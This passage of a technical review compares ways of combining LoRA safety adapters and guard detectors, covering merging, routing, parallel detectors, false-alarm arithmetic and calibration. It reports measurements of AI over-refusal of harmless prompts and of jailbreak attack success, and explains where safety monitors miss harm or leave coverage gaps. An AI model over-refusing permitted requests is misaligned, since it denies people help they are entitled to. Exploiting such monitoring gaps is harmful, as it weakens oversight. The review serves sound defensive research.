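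The paper's own merging method, RESM, scored highest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RESM improved on the original model by 14.97% and the best data mixture improved on it by 10.16%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the gains were 3.36% and 1.53%. The paper concludes that merging is a good alternative to mixing data.

How well merging works depends heavily on the method. Of the twelve existing methods tested, three beat the best mixture on Llama-3 and three did on Mistral, but only TSVM did so on both. Like RESM, TSVM breaks each model's update into its strongest directions and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. Plain TIES gained 0.49% on Llama-3, less than any of the three mixtures.

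The headline figure is also a poor measure of safety. It averages the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which were 1.41%, 8.79% and 34.72% for RESM on Llama-3, so harmlessness accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The harmlessness score averages the share of safe responses to Salad-Bench's 1,817 harmful prompts and the share of OR-Bench's 1,319 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers.

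| | Llama-3: safe responses | Llama-3: harmless prompts answered | Mistral: safe responses | Mistral: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.16 | 26.97 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Trained only for harmlessness | 92.36 | 27.92 | 85.43 | 69.54 |
| Best data mixture | 92.10 | 50.11 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| TSVM merge | 89.43 | 67.76 | 83.25 | 78.51 |
| RESM merge | 89.92 | 69.27 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

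On Llama-3, the improvement in "harmlessness" comes entirely from less over-refusal. The merged model answered far more harmless prompts but was slightly less safe on harmful ones. The drop in safety from 91.16 to 89.92 is small enough to be chance, but the merged model was also less safe than the model trained only for harmlessness. It failed on 10.08% of Salad-Bench, compared with 7.64% for that model, and this increase of about a third is harder to attribute to chance. A model that refuses less will let more harmful requests through, so merging may have shifted the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal without damaging what the model had learned about harm.

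Much of the fall in over-refusal probably came from the training data. One of the merged models, trained on the datasets that reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, answered 58.86% of the OR-Bench prompts on its own.

On Mistral, the RESM merge kept about 84% of the safety that harmlessness training had added, and it answered more harmless prompts than either the original model or the model trained only for harmlessness. Joint training on the best data mixture kept only about half. Merging was therefore better than joint training on both measures for Mistral, while on Llama-3 the merged model answered more harmless prompts but was somewhat less safe.

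In the separate models, training for one goal also affected performance on others. Training Mistral for honesty raised its Salad-Bench safety score from 78.07 to 83.98, but reduced the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts it answered from 74.68% to 60.82%. Training it for harmlessness reduced its honesty score from 62.17 to 59.00. The honesty test has 500 prompts, so a three-point change could easily be chance, but the drop of nearly 14 points on OR-Bench is not. Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. If honesty training can cause over-refusal as a side effect, adapters that all teach refusal seem even more likely to cause it.

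### Adapters for separate harms

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that trains a separate refusal adapter for each harm category, merges them and reports the result for every category, though one may exist. The closest merging experiment is the one by Xu and colleagues described earlier, in which four adapters for toxic comments kept almost all of their accuracy. Those adapters only labelled comments, so the experiment could not measure refusals.

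In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied adapters meant for authorized professional users in different domains. They found that these adapters could mostly be added together, but that single adapters also affected related domains left out of their training.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) avoids merging by training one network that takes descriptions of the active safety policies and generates a single LoRA adapter for that set. Different users may need different sets of policies, and n policies can form 2ⁿ sets, too many to train a model for each. With this method, there are no separately trained adapters to interfere with each other, but one team has to train on all the policies jointly.

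With every policy switched on, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely to 97.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.0% for the base model and 97.0% for a model trained directly on the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang also tested an earlier version of the system, without the final stage of training, with the policy for each prompt's own category switched off. It still responded safely to 90.9% of prompts. This is well above the base model's rate, so the other policies may have protected that category too, as expected if refusal relies on a shared mechanism. But the generator had also seen prompts from that category during training, which could explain part of the result.

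A team with separate adapters could use the same comparison to see what happens if it leaves one out. If the merged model still handled fraud prompts safely without the fraud adapter, that would be reassuring about coverage, but it would also mean that the other adapters affect responses to fraud prompts. They might then also affect responses to harmless questions about money.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, come nearest to the ideal test, although they use no adapters. For each of seven harm categories, they compute the direction in the model's activations that leads from unsafe examples to safe ones. For each prompt, their method, CAM-Steer, estimates how strongly the prompt resembles the unsafe examples in each category. It then turns the activation towards the sum of the seven directions, weighted by those estimates. The table shows the percentage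 of safe responses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to 200 harmful prompts in each category.

| | No steering | SafeSteer | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Drugs | 60.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 |
| Financial crime | 62.5 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Privacy | 77.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Self-harm | 86.5 | 89.0 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.5 | 75.5 | 98.0 |
| Violence | 60.5 | 76.0 | 87.5 |

SafeSteer, an older method, also has a direction for each category. Wang and colleagues gave it each prompt's category, so it is comparable to an adapter working alone on its own category. Combining the directions did better than SafeSteer in six categories, and in the seventh, hate, the two methods differed by one prompt.

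This is encouraging because it shows that a system can combine seven category-specific corrections without an obvious loss in any of them. The combination may not have caused the improvement, though, because CAM-Steer also differs from SafeSteer in how it changes the activations and sets the strength. CAM-Steer is also more like routing than merging, because its weights depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues designed it to leave harmless questions nearly untouched.

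A merging study could reuse this design. With seven adapters, filling the interaction table would take 30 sets, or 42,000 responses at 200 prompts per category. That would be enough to detect a rise in a category's failure rate from 5% to about 13%, but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

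## Routing each input to one adapter

A router that applies only the hate adapter to a hateful prompt removes the fraud adapter's disturbance, B₂A₂h₁. The adapters don't have to be orthogonal, and teams don't need to know anything about each other's data. But the router can choose the wrong adapter for an input.

### One router and six correctors

Campbell and colleagues, at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, combine their six correctors with a router. The system works in four steps:

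1. The base model answers the user's prompt as usual.
2. A router reads the prompt and the answer and scores seven labels: harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behavior, violence and "no harm".
3. The system takes the label with the highest score. If that is "no harm", the user gets the original answer.
4. Otherwise the system switches on the adapter for that label, which writes a corrected answer.

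The categories are broad. Fraud counts as unethical behavior, self-harm counts as violence, and the "harm" label is a catch-all for anything universally harmful.

The router is also an adapter on the same base model, with a final layer that scores the labels instead of predicting the next word. A team has to retrain the router whenever it adds or removes a corrector.

### Reusing the base model's work

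Switching to an adapter in the middle of a conversation is normally slow. For each token, every layer of a language model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The software stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter usually changes the vectors, so the adapted model can't reuse the stored ones and has to process the whole conversation again.

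Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only to the tokens that follow a short trigger text. If the trigger starts at token s, a weight matrix in the model acts on the input xₜ of token t as follows:

W₀xₜ for t < s

(W₀ + BA)xₜ for t ≥ s

In this kind of model, a token's vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones, so nothing after the trigger can change the vectors before it. The base model has already stored those vectors, so the adapter can use them directly.

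Suppose the conversation is 4,000 tokens long and each trigger is 10. With ordinary LoRA, the router processes 4,010 tokens, and the corrector then processes about as many before it can write its first word. With activated LoRA, each processes only its 10-token trigger. Campbell and colleagues ran five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card. The delay before the first word grew with conversation length under ordinary LoRA but stayed constant under activated LoRA.

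The software that runs the model also has to detect that the stored vectors are reusable. The widely used program vLLM labels each block of its cache with a hash computed from the block's tokens, all earlier tokens and the name of the active adapter. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) changes the hash to include the adapter's name only after the trigger. Blocks before the trigger then have the same hash for the base model and every adapter, so each can reuse vectors that another has computed.

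Under this restriction, an adapter can change how the model uses its encoding of the answer under review, but not the encoding itself. Greenewald and colleagues still report accuracy competitive with ordinary LoRA. The savings also depend on the adapters belonging to the model that wrote the answer, so a team checking another model's output would lose those savings.

### How well the system worked

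Campbell and colleagues took their examples from three public safety datasets, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. Each example consists of a prompt, a harmful response and a safe response to the same prompt, which serves as the model correction. They compared three ways of training the system:

- **Trained router:** train each corrector on its own harm, freeze all six, then train the router.
- **Joint trained router:** train each corrector on its own harm, then continue training the correctors together with the router.
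- **Cold start:** train the router and all the correctors together from the beginning.

The router did about equally well on all three datasets, with an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of the router's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Campbell and colleagues averaged it across the labels, giving common ones more weight, so a router could score above 80% and still miss most cases of a rare harm. Of the models they tried as routers without further training, only Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well, on two of the three datasets. Their own router worked well even on a 2-billion-parameter Granite model.

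The reference labels in this test came from IBM's guard model Granite Guardian, not from people, so the F1 score measures agreement with that model. If Granite Guardian misses a certain kind of veiled threat, the router learns to miss it too, and the test counts the miss as correct.

Campbell and colleagues asked two other language models whether each corrected answer was better than the original on the relevant harm. The table gives the share of SafeRLHF comparisons that the correction won for the 2-billion-parameter Granite model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

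| | Granite with no adapter | Corrector alone | Trained router | Joint trained router | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Profanity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Social bias | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Unethical behavior | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

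The first two columns are almost identical. The untuned Granite model corrected harmful answers about as well as the six specialized adapters, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge. The test may be too easy to show a difference, since a correction only has to beat a harmful answer, and a bare refusal could often do that. The judges also looked at one harm at a time, so a correction could win even if it was irrelevant to the question or left another harm in place. Still, these results give a team little reason to train six correctors unless it has rules that the base model doesn't already follow.

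The correctors are frozen in the set-up shown in the third column, so the fall in the average from 0.99 to 0.91 probably comes mostly from the router choosing the wrong corrector or none. The other two set-ups did worse on average, possibly because misrouted examples train the wrong corrector and make the correctors less specialized. The differences between the set-ups were smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures for sexual content are the least reliable, because the judges sometimes disagreed widely. For example, the first judge gave the cold-start system 0.86 and the second gave it 0.48.

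### Two worked examples

Campbell and colleagues limit their method to one harm per answer. Suppose an answer describes an assault and also insults an ethnic group, and the router scores violence at 0.45, social bias at 0.40 and the other labels at 0.15 combined. The system chooses the violence corrector, which was trained to remove violence, so the insult may well remain. Running the router again on the corrected answer might catch the insult but would require another pass, and Campbell and colleagues did not test this.

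An answer with two harms can go uncorrected. Suppose the scores are 0.36 for "no harm", 0.33 for violence and 0.31 for bias. If these are read as probabilities, the answer has a 64% chance of being harmful, but the user still gets the original answer because "no harm" has the highest single score. A team could avoid this without retraining anything by first comparing the "no harm" score with the total of the six harm scores, then choosing a corrector if the total is higher.

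The second example concerns the success rate of the whole system. Suppose the router chooses the right corrector for 85% of harmful answers, and the right corrector would fix 90% of them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the system fixes

0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

of harmful answers. In practice the failures may be related, for example because coded language confuses both the router and the corrector. If they overlap as much as possible, the system fixes 85%, and if they never overlap, it fixes 75%. In the independent case, perfect correctors would raise the total only to 85%, while a perfect router would raise it to 90%.

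This calculation treats every misrouted answer as a failure, which is too pessimistic if the wrong corrector sometimes helps. If it fixed half of the misrouted 15%, the total would be 84%. Correctors probably do fix some harms outside their own category, especially the one for general harm. But if the router labels a harmful answer "no harm", no corrector is applied and the answer stays harmful.

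### Routing, merging and ensembling compared

The most direct comparison of routing with merging comes from ordinary language tasks. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) started from a public library of LoRA adapters for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with one adapter for each of 256 tasks. The library's creators had also grouped the tasks into ten clusters by how similar the adapters' weights were, and trained one new adapter per cluster. Lotfi and colleagues combined these ten adapters in several ways and measured the average loss on all 256 tasks.

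From best to worst, the main methods ranked as follows:

| Method | How it combines the adapters | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses the right cluster's adapter, given the name of the task | 1 |
| Learned routing | Mixes the adapters' weights differently for each input and layer | 1 |
| Learned ensembling | Averages the ten models' predictions, using fixed learned weights | 10 |
| Equal ensembling | Averages the ten models' predictions equally | 10 |
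| Learned merging | Merges the adapters, using fixed learned weights | 1 |
| Equal merging | Averages the adapters | 1 |
| One shared adapter | Trains a single adapter on all 256 tasks | 1 |

Learned routing performed almost as well as the oracle, which can't be used in practice because a real system doesn't know which task an input belongs to. Lotfi and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of adapters and found that choosing the right adapter for each input beat any fixed blend of the two. They merged adapters by averaging A and B separately, which introduces the cross terms described earlier, but merging the full products did only slightly better.

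It is surprising that the shared adapter came last, because joint training beat merging in several of the experiments described earlier. The shared adapter may have been too small for 256 tasks. The library's adapters had rank 4, and ten of them have ten times the capacity of one. Training a single adapter for a dozen harm categories would be much easier.

Learned routing adds a small routing matrix to every adapted layer, and with many adapters these matrices can contain more parameters than the adapters themselves. Lotfi and colleagues also trained the router on data from all 256 tasks. Doing the same for a safety system would mean pooling examples from every harm category, which separate adapters were supposed to avoid.

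Their learned router mixes adapters, whereas Campbell and colleagues' router chooses one. This difference may not matter much if the router is good. Using only the learned router's highest-weighted adapter, instead of its top four, changed the loss by only 0.013. The same restriction changed the loss by 0.303 for Arrow, which derives its routing from the adapters' weights without training.

The adapter trained on an input's task isn't always the best choice either. Of the 256 original adapters, 58 were not the best for the task they were trained on. Similarly, a fraud adapter might handle some fraud prompts worse than another category's adapter, particularly if the fraud adapter had little training data.

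### Routing without a trained router

A team can also decide in advance which prompts belong to which adapter. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026) did this with the INFLENS method in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*. They combined seven safety-related datasets, covering harmful content, hallucination, jailbreaks, privacy, over-refusal, prompt injection and policy violations, and trained seven LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

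INFLENS first turns each prompt into a point on a map with seven axes, one for each dataset. Each adapter also has a position on the map, and its influence on a prompt shrinks with distance. Adapter i's share of a prompt at point b is

f(xᵢ, b) / (f(x₁, b) + … + f(x₇, b))

where xᵢ is the adapter's position and f is the influence function. For example, suppose f is a bell curve, one adapter is one standard deviation from the prompt, another is two, and the rest are too far away to matter. Their influences are 0.61 and 0.14, so their shares are about 82% and 18%. During training, the shares determine how much each adapter learns from the prompt. Afterwards, the system can send a new prompt to the adapter with the largest share.

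An algorithm moves each position to increase its adapter's average share. When several positions are crowded into one region, moving one away increases its adapter's share, so the adapters spread out. This competition is the game in the paper's title, but it may not be essential, since positions from a standard clustering algorithm worked about as well. The method also depends on labels, because Lovett and colleagues used the datasets' labels to draw the axes.

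The adapter with the largest share also had the lowest loss on about 90% of held-out prompts, compared with about 15% when Lovett and colleagues shuffled the shares among the prompts. In another set of runs, on three different splits of the data, the figure was 71% to 73%. In both cases, loss measures how well an adapter predicts the text of the conversation, including the user's prompt. Nearly half of the records contained only a prompt and no response. The result therefore shows that the adapters specialized as planned, but not that the router picks the safest adapter.

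A more practical result comes from tracing harmful answers back to an adapter. The combined system complied with 51% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and 94% of those requests went to a single adapter, which specialized in mixed harmful requests. Lovett and colleagues retrained only that adapter, on safe responses:

| Change to the system | HarmBench attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
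| None | 0.51 | 0.4% |
| Retrain the responsible adapter | 0.02 | 6.8% |
| Remove the responsible adapter's training | 0.06 | 10.6% |
| Retrain two adapters | 0.02 | 30.9% |
| Retrain all seven adapters | 0.00 | 36.9% |

Retraining one adapter barely changed the model's ability to follow instructions. As a control, Lovett and colleagues trained the privacy adapter on the same safe data, and attack success stayed at 0.50. Repairing one adapter therefore mostly affects the prompts routed to it. A merged model lacks this separation, so a team that retrained one adapter would have to test every category again.

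Most of the drop in attack success from 0.51 to 0.02, however, came from undoing damage that an adapter had caused. The base model's own attack success was only 0.05. The adapters had become unsafe because their training data included unsafe responses and bare harmful prompts. Resetting the responsible adapter, which leaves the base model to answer those prompts alone, lowered attack success to 0.06 without retraining. On a second split of the data, retraining the adapter lowered attack success from 0.60 to 0.05, a smaller drop than Lovett and colleagues had predicted.

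### Mixing several adapters for one input

Some systems mix a few adapters for each input, which softens the effect of a wrong choice but brings back some interference. LoGo, the method in *LoRA on the Go*, needs no trained router. It attaches all the adapters at once, runs the input through the model and measures how strongly each adapter responds in the last block:

sᵢ = ‖BᵢAᵢh‖

It keeps the 20 highest-scoring adapters out of 260 in the experiments and adds up their outputs with weights proportional to s.

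This score is the length of the disturbance described in the earlier sections. LoGo treats a strong response as a sign that the adapter is relevant, but a fraud adapter that interferes badly with hateful prompts also responds strongly to them. In tests on ordinary tasks, the strongest responses tended to come from adapters trained on similar tasks. Adapters for different harms may be harder to tell apart this way because harmful prompts have much in common.

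The opposed pairs mentioned earlier, about 16% of those LoGo selected together, had opposing effects on the activations. *LoRA on the Go* concludes that destructive interference isn't a dominant effect.

Mixing 20 adapters beat using only the top one on three of five groups of tasks, roughly tied on one and lost on one:

| | No adapter | Top adapter only | LoGo, 20 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 27.3 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
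| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 40.7 | 50.2 |
| Answering factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 35.9 |

On three of the groups, the top adapter did worse than no adapter. A clearly wrong adapter can do more damage. In another test, the base model scored 3.8% on school mathematics problems, an adapter trained on mathematics scored 14.6%, and one trained on creative writing scored 1.4%.

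Mixing safety adapters has the same weakness as averaging them, because an adapter that gets 30% of the weight acts at 30% of its strength.

Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, always combine two adapters, one central and one specific. The central adapter learns general safety knowledge from all the data. The specific adapters are not divided by harm category, as the design might suggest, but by the language model that the guard protects. There is one for GPT-3.5, one for Claude, one for Gemma and so on, because a request that one model refuses may succeed with another. The guard computes

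Wx + γ · central(x) + (1 − γ) · specific(x)

and worked best with γ around 0.7, which gives most of the weight to the central adapter. When protecting GPT-3.5, the guard had an F1 score of 0.89 with both adapters, 0.86 without the central one and 0.87 without the specific one.

The operator of LS-Guard knows which model the guard is protecting, and therefore which specific adapter to use. This avoids the routing errors that affect a system with a separate adapter for each harm category. But a team could borrow the design by keeping a general safety adapter on for every prompt and using a router to add the one for hate or fraud. If the router chose the wrong adapter, the general adapter's protection would remain in place. *LS-Guard* does not test this arrangement.

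### When the router is wrong

Lovett and colleagues also tested their router on seven unseen datasets, one for each type of training data. The table shows how many prompts reached the adapter for their category.

| Category | Held-out prompts from the training datasets | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 84% | 26% |
| Hallucination | 98% | 16% |
| Jailbreaks | 100% | 20% |
| Privacy | 98% | 90% |
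| Over-refusal | 93% | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 94% | 13% |
| Policy violations | 69% | 16% |

Routing an input to an adapter other than its category's own can lower the loss, as it did for over-refusal, prompt injection and policy violations. It hurt performance on harmful content, where the harm adapter was the best one for 72% of the new records but the router sent it only 26% of them.

Lovett and colleagues tried to fix this by training the harm adapter on a second source of harmful prompts. The adapter improved, but the share of new prompts that reached it hardly changed, so the improvement didn't help with prompts routed elsewhere.

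The router can also send harmless prompts to the wrong adapter. On each data split, it sent between 118 and 176 of 1,319 school mathematics problems to the privacy adapter, apparently because they contained many names. The adapter then rewrote the problems with the names masked instead of solving them. Testing the privacy adapter only on privacy prompts would not reveal this off-target effect.

Routing therefore avoids interference between adapters but can create coverage gaps. In a merged model, the hate adapter acts on every hateful prompt, though the other adapters may weaken it. In a routed system, it works at full strength, but only on the prompts it receives. If the router sends a hateful prompt to another adapter, and neither that adapter nor the base model stops it, the prompt falls into a coverage gap even though the hate adapter could have handled it. Such gaps are easy to miss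 when the test prompts come from the same sources as the training data, as the difference between 84% and 26% shows.

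## Running detectors side by side and combining their verdicts

A team can avoid a router's mistakes by running every detector on every input and blocking the input if any detector flags it as harmful. Because the adapters' weights never mix, adding a fraud adapter can't make the system miss a hateful prompt it used to block, as long as the thresholds stay fixed. The system can only block more inputs, and some of those it blocks will be harmless.

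Some developers already build the parts for this design. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) trained four separate LoRA adapters on Google's Gemma-3n to detect toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes serving software that runs LoRA-based detectors for jailbreaks and personal data at the same time, so the delay depends on the slowest one. Operators can combine the verdicts with AND and OR rules, for example to apply strict jailbreak detection only to questions about finance.

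### False alarms add up

Suppose each of n detectors wrongly flags a share f of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent. A harmless input gets through only if all n detectors pass it, so the share that the system blocks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 2%, six detectors block 11.4% of harmless inputs and thirteen block 23.1%.

To keep the total at 2% with six detectors, the team has to solve the formula for f:

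f = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/6) ≈ 0.34%

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that it assumes the detectors' errors are independent, while the simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the total by the number of detectors, works however the errors are related. Here Bonferroni gives 0.33%, so the team loses almost nothing by using it. It also allows unequal shares, so a team could give 1% to the child-exploitation detector and 0.2% to each of the other five.

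A stricter threshold also catches less harm. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless inputs, and it catches 80% of harmful inputs when it flags 2% of harmless ones. If it may flag only 0.34% of harmless inputs, it catches about 57% of harmful ones, and at the 0.16% that thirteen detectors would need, about 48%. The hate adapter now catches fewer hateful prompts because the team added other adapters, so they still interfere with it, but through the decision rule rather than through the weights.

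The accuracy and F1 scores that Avinash and colleagues published imply that their adapters wrongly flagged about 1.3% of harmless texts for toxicity, 6.9% for sexism, 14.7% for privacy and 2.7% for prompt injection. At those rates, four detectors whose errors were independent would together block about 24% of harmless texts. The rate for ordinary messages could be much lower, since the harmless texts in a privacy test set are probably unusually hard for a privacy detector. Avinash and colleagues tested each adapter only on its own category's test set, so their results don't show the combined rate for ordinary messages. To measure it, a team would need to run all four adapters on the same harmless messages and count how many trigger at least one.

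### When detectors make the same mistakes

It is rarely safe to assume that detectors make errors independently, and correlated errors have opposite effects on false alarms and misses. The table shows two detectors for the same harm, each of which catches 80% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 96% | 80% |
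| Harmless inputs blocked | 4% | 2% |

The false-alarm rate of the whole system lies between the highest rate of any single detector and the sum of all the rates. For six detectors at 2% each, that is between 2% and 12%. The 11.4% rate for independent detectors is therefore close to the worst case. The combined rate would be lower if the detectors wrongly flagged the same harmless prompts, such as questions about killing a computer process.

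For misses, let m be the share of harmful inputs that each detector misses and φ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + φm(1 − m)

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judged whether an AI agent's proposed actions were harmful. The median across pairs of judges was 0.43 under the stricter of two definitions of a miss. At that correlation, the two detectors in the table would catch 89% of harmful inputs. Under the looser definition, two judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% of the actions were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When one of those judges was paired with a list of text-matching rules, 1.3% were missed by both, close to what independence predicts for that pair.

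*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) also found that combining different kinds of detector helped. The researchers took a weighted average of the scores from a separate classifier and a probe that reads the main model's activations, and this let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. Pairing two separate classifiers helped much less, and their scores were more closely correlated. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test set, which probably inflates every pair's results somewhat.

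Two LoRA detectors that share a base model are more alike than a judge and a list of rules, so their errors may well be correlated. But guards from different developers can also agree closely. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guards on ordinary text and found a kappa of 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The third guard, Llama Guard, was the outlier. Kappa also counts agreement on correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the guards share.

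The 96% in the table applies only when both detectors look for the same harm. A fraud adapter isn't designed to catch hateful prompts that another detector misses. It can wrongly flag any harmless prompt, but it mostly helps only with fraud. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but also let through most prompts that break only one rule.

### Calibration

A detector usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm. That is correct only if the detector is **calibrated**, meaning that predictions made with confidence p turn out to be right a share p of the time. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

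ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. If a detector makes 80 predictions with confidence 0.95 and gets 60 right, and makes 20 with confidence 0.6 and gets 12 right, its error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16%.

Real guard models are often this far off or further. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for labelling prompts and 11.4% for responses. Most models were overconfident, and the error varied greatly between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

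Separately trained detectors are miscalibrated in different ways, so their raw scores are not comparable. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score by a number T fitted on labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) fitted T for six general-purpose models acting as moderators and got values from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw score of 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6, so the corrected score is 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. A system that compared raw scores would treat these two predictions as equally certain.

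A detector's scores also depend on the share of harmful examples in its training data. Harmful examples made up 69% of the sexism data that Avinash and colleagues collected and 24% of the toxicity data. If a text offers no evidence either way, a sexism detector calibrated to its own data should score it 0.69, and a toxicity detector should score it 0.24. With a common threshold of 0.5, the system would block the text for sexism. On real traffic, where harm is rarer, both scores would be far too high.

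The any-detector rule doesn't require calibrated probabilities, because a team can give each detector its own threshold, chosen to flag a fixed share of a large sample of harmless prompts. Calibration becomes necessary when the system uses one threshold for all detectors, averages their scores, or reports the category with the highest score. Calibrating by temperature scaling doesn't change how a detector ranks its inputs, so it can't make a poor detector better at separating harmful from harmless text. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other model.

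Choosing thresholds by false-alarm rate also has problems. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of real conversations. On a second collection, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. One guard's scores were so close to 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decided some verdicts. A limit of 0.34% would be even harder to set, because only 34 prompts in a sample of 10,000 harmless ones would score above the threshold.

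### Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters

Twelve LoRA detectors need twelve runs of the model for each input. The disentangled adapters that Krishna and colleagues developed at Apple avoid most of this computation. They take the base model's activations as input but never change them, so the base model generates its answer as usual while the adapters run alongside it.

Krishna and colleagues tested three designs. The simplest is a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. The second is a stack of small layers that reads from every layer of the base model. The third, ladder side-tuning, runs a miniature language model alongside the base model, with vectors one sixteenth the size, and feeds it activations from every layer. Each detector adds less than 1% to the computation, so twelve of the largest would add roughly 10%. The measured delay for one was higher, about 5%, but the researchers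 had not optimized the software for speed. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes an adapter with a similar aim, which shares the model's weights and stored vectors and checks text token by token as the model generates it.

The next table gives AUC results for Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one.

| Detector | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe responses | Hallucination |
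|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Ladder side-tuning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Full-size LoRA guard | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The ladder adapter matched or beat the full-size LoRA guard on this model. On Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, the LoRA guard was better on all four tasks, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. The ladder adapter outperforms the small separate model mostly in detecting hallucinations, which here are summaries that contradict their source. Reusing the larger model's activations seems to matter most for this task.

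Krishna and colleagues trained each of the four detector adapters for one task and scored it on that task. They did not run the four together or measure their joint false alarms.

A second experiment does combine adapters, but they have different jobs. One is a general detector of unsafe prompts. The other is an alignment adapter, which predicts safer next words. If z is the base model's set of scores for the next word and z′ is the adapter's, the system chooses words from

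λz + (1 − λ)z′

The detector sets λ to 1 for prompts it classifies as safe, so the base model answers alone, and to a lower value for prompts it classifies as unsafe. That lower value is 0 in the results below. The base model was Zephyr-7B, which has had no explicit safety training.

| | MT-Bench (helpfulness) | StrongREJECT (harmfulness) | JailbreakBench (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 0.58 | 15 |
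| LoRA safety training, always on | 6.37 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Detector with small alignment adapter | 6.89 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Detector with larger alignment adapter | 7.07 | 0.11 | 55 |

With the detector, the small adapter cut the StrongREJECT harmfulness score by 93%, from 0.58 to 0.04, and Krishna and colleagues report that the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench performance. The always-on LoRA adapter kept 90%. Without the detector, the best setting of the same small adapter cut harmfulness by only 45% and kept 91% of MT-Bench performance.

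Some of the StrongREJECT gain may come from poor answers, because the benchmark also gives low harmfulness scores to unhelpful text. Krishna and colleagues say this happened with an earlier version of the small adapter, which wrote badly. The higher JailbreakBench score suggests the gain is at least partly real.

With this pairing, a false alarm does less harm, because a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets a more cautious answer instead of a block. But it doesn't show how adapters for different harms behave together. Krishna and colleagues never combined more than two modules and name larger combinations as future work.

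### How much each added detector contributes

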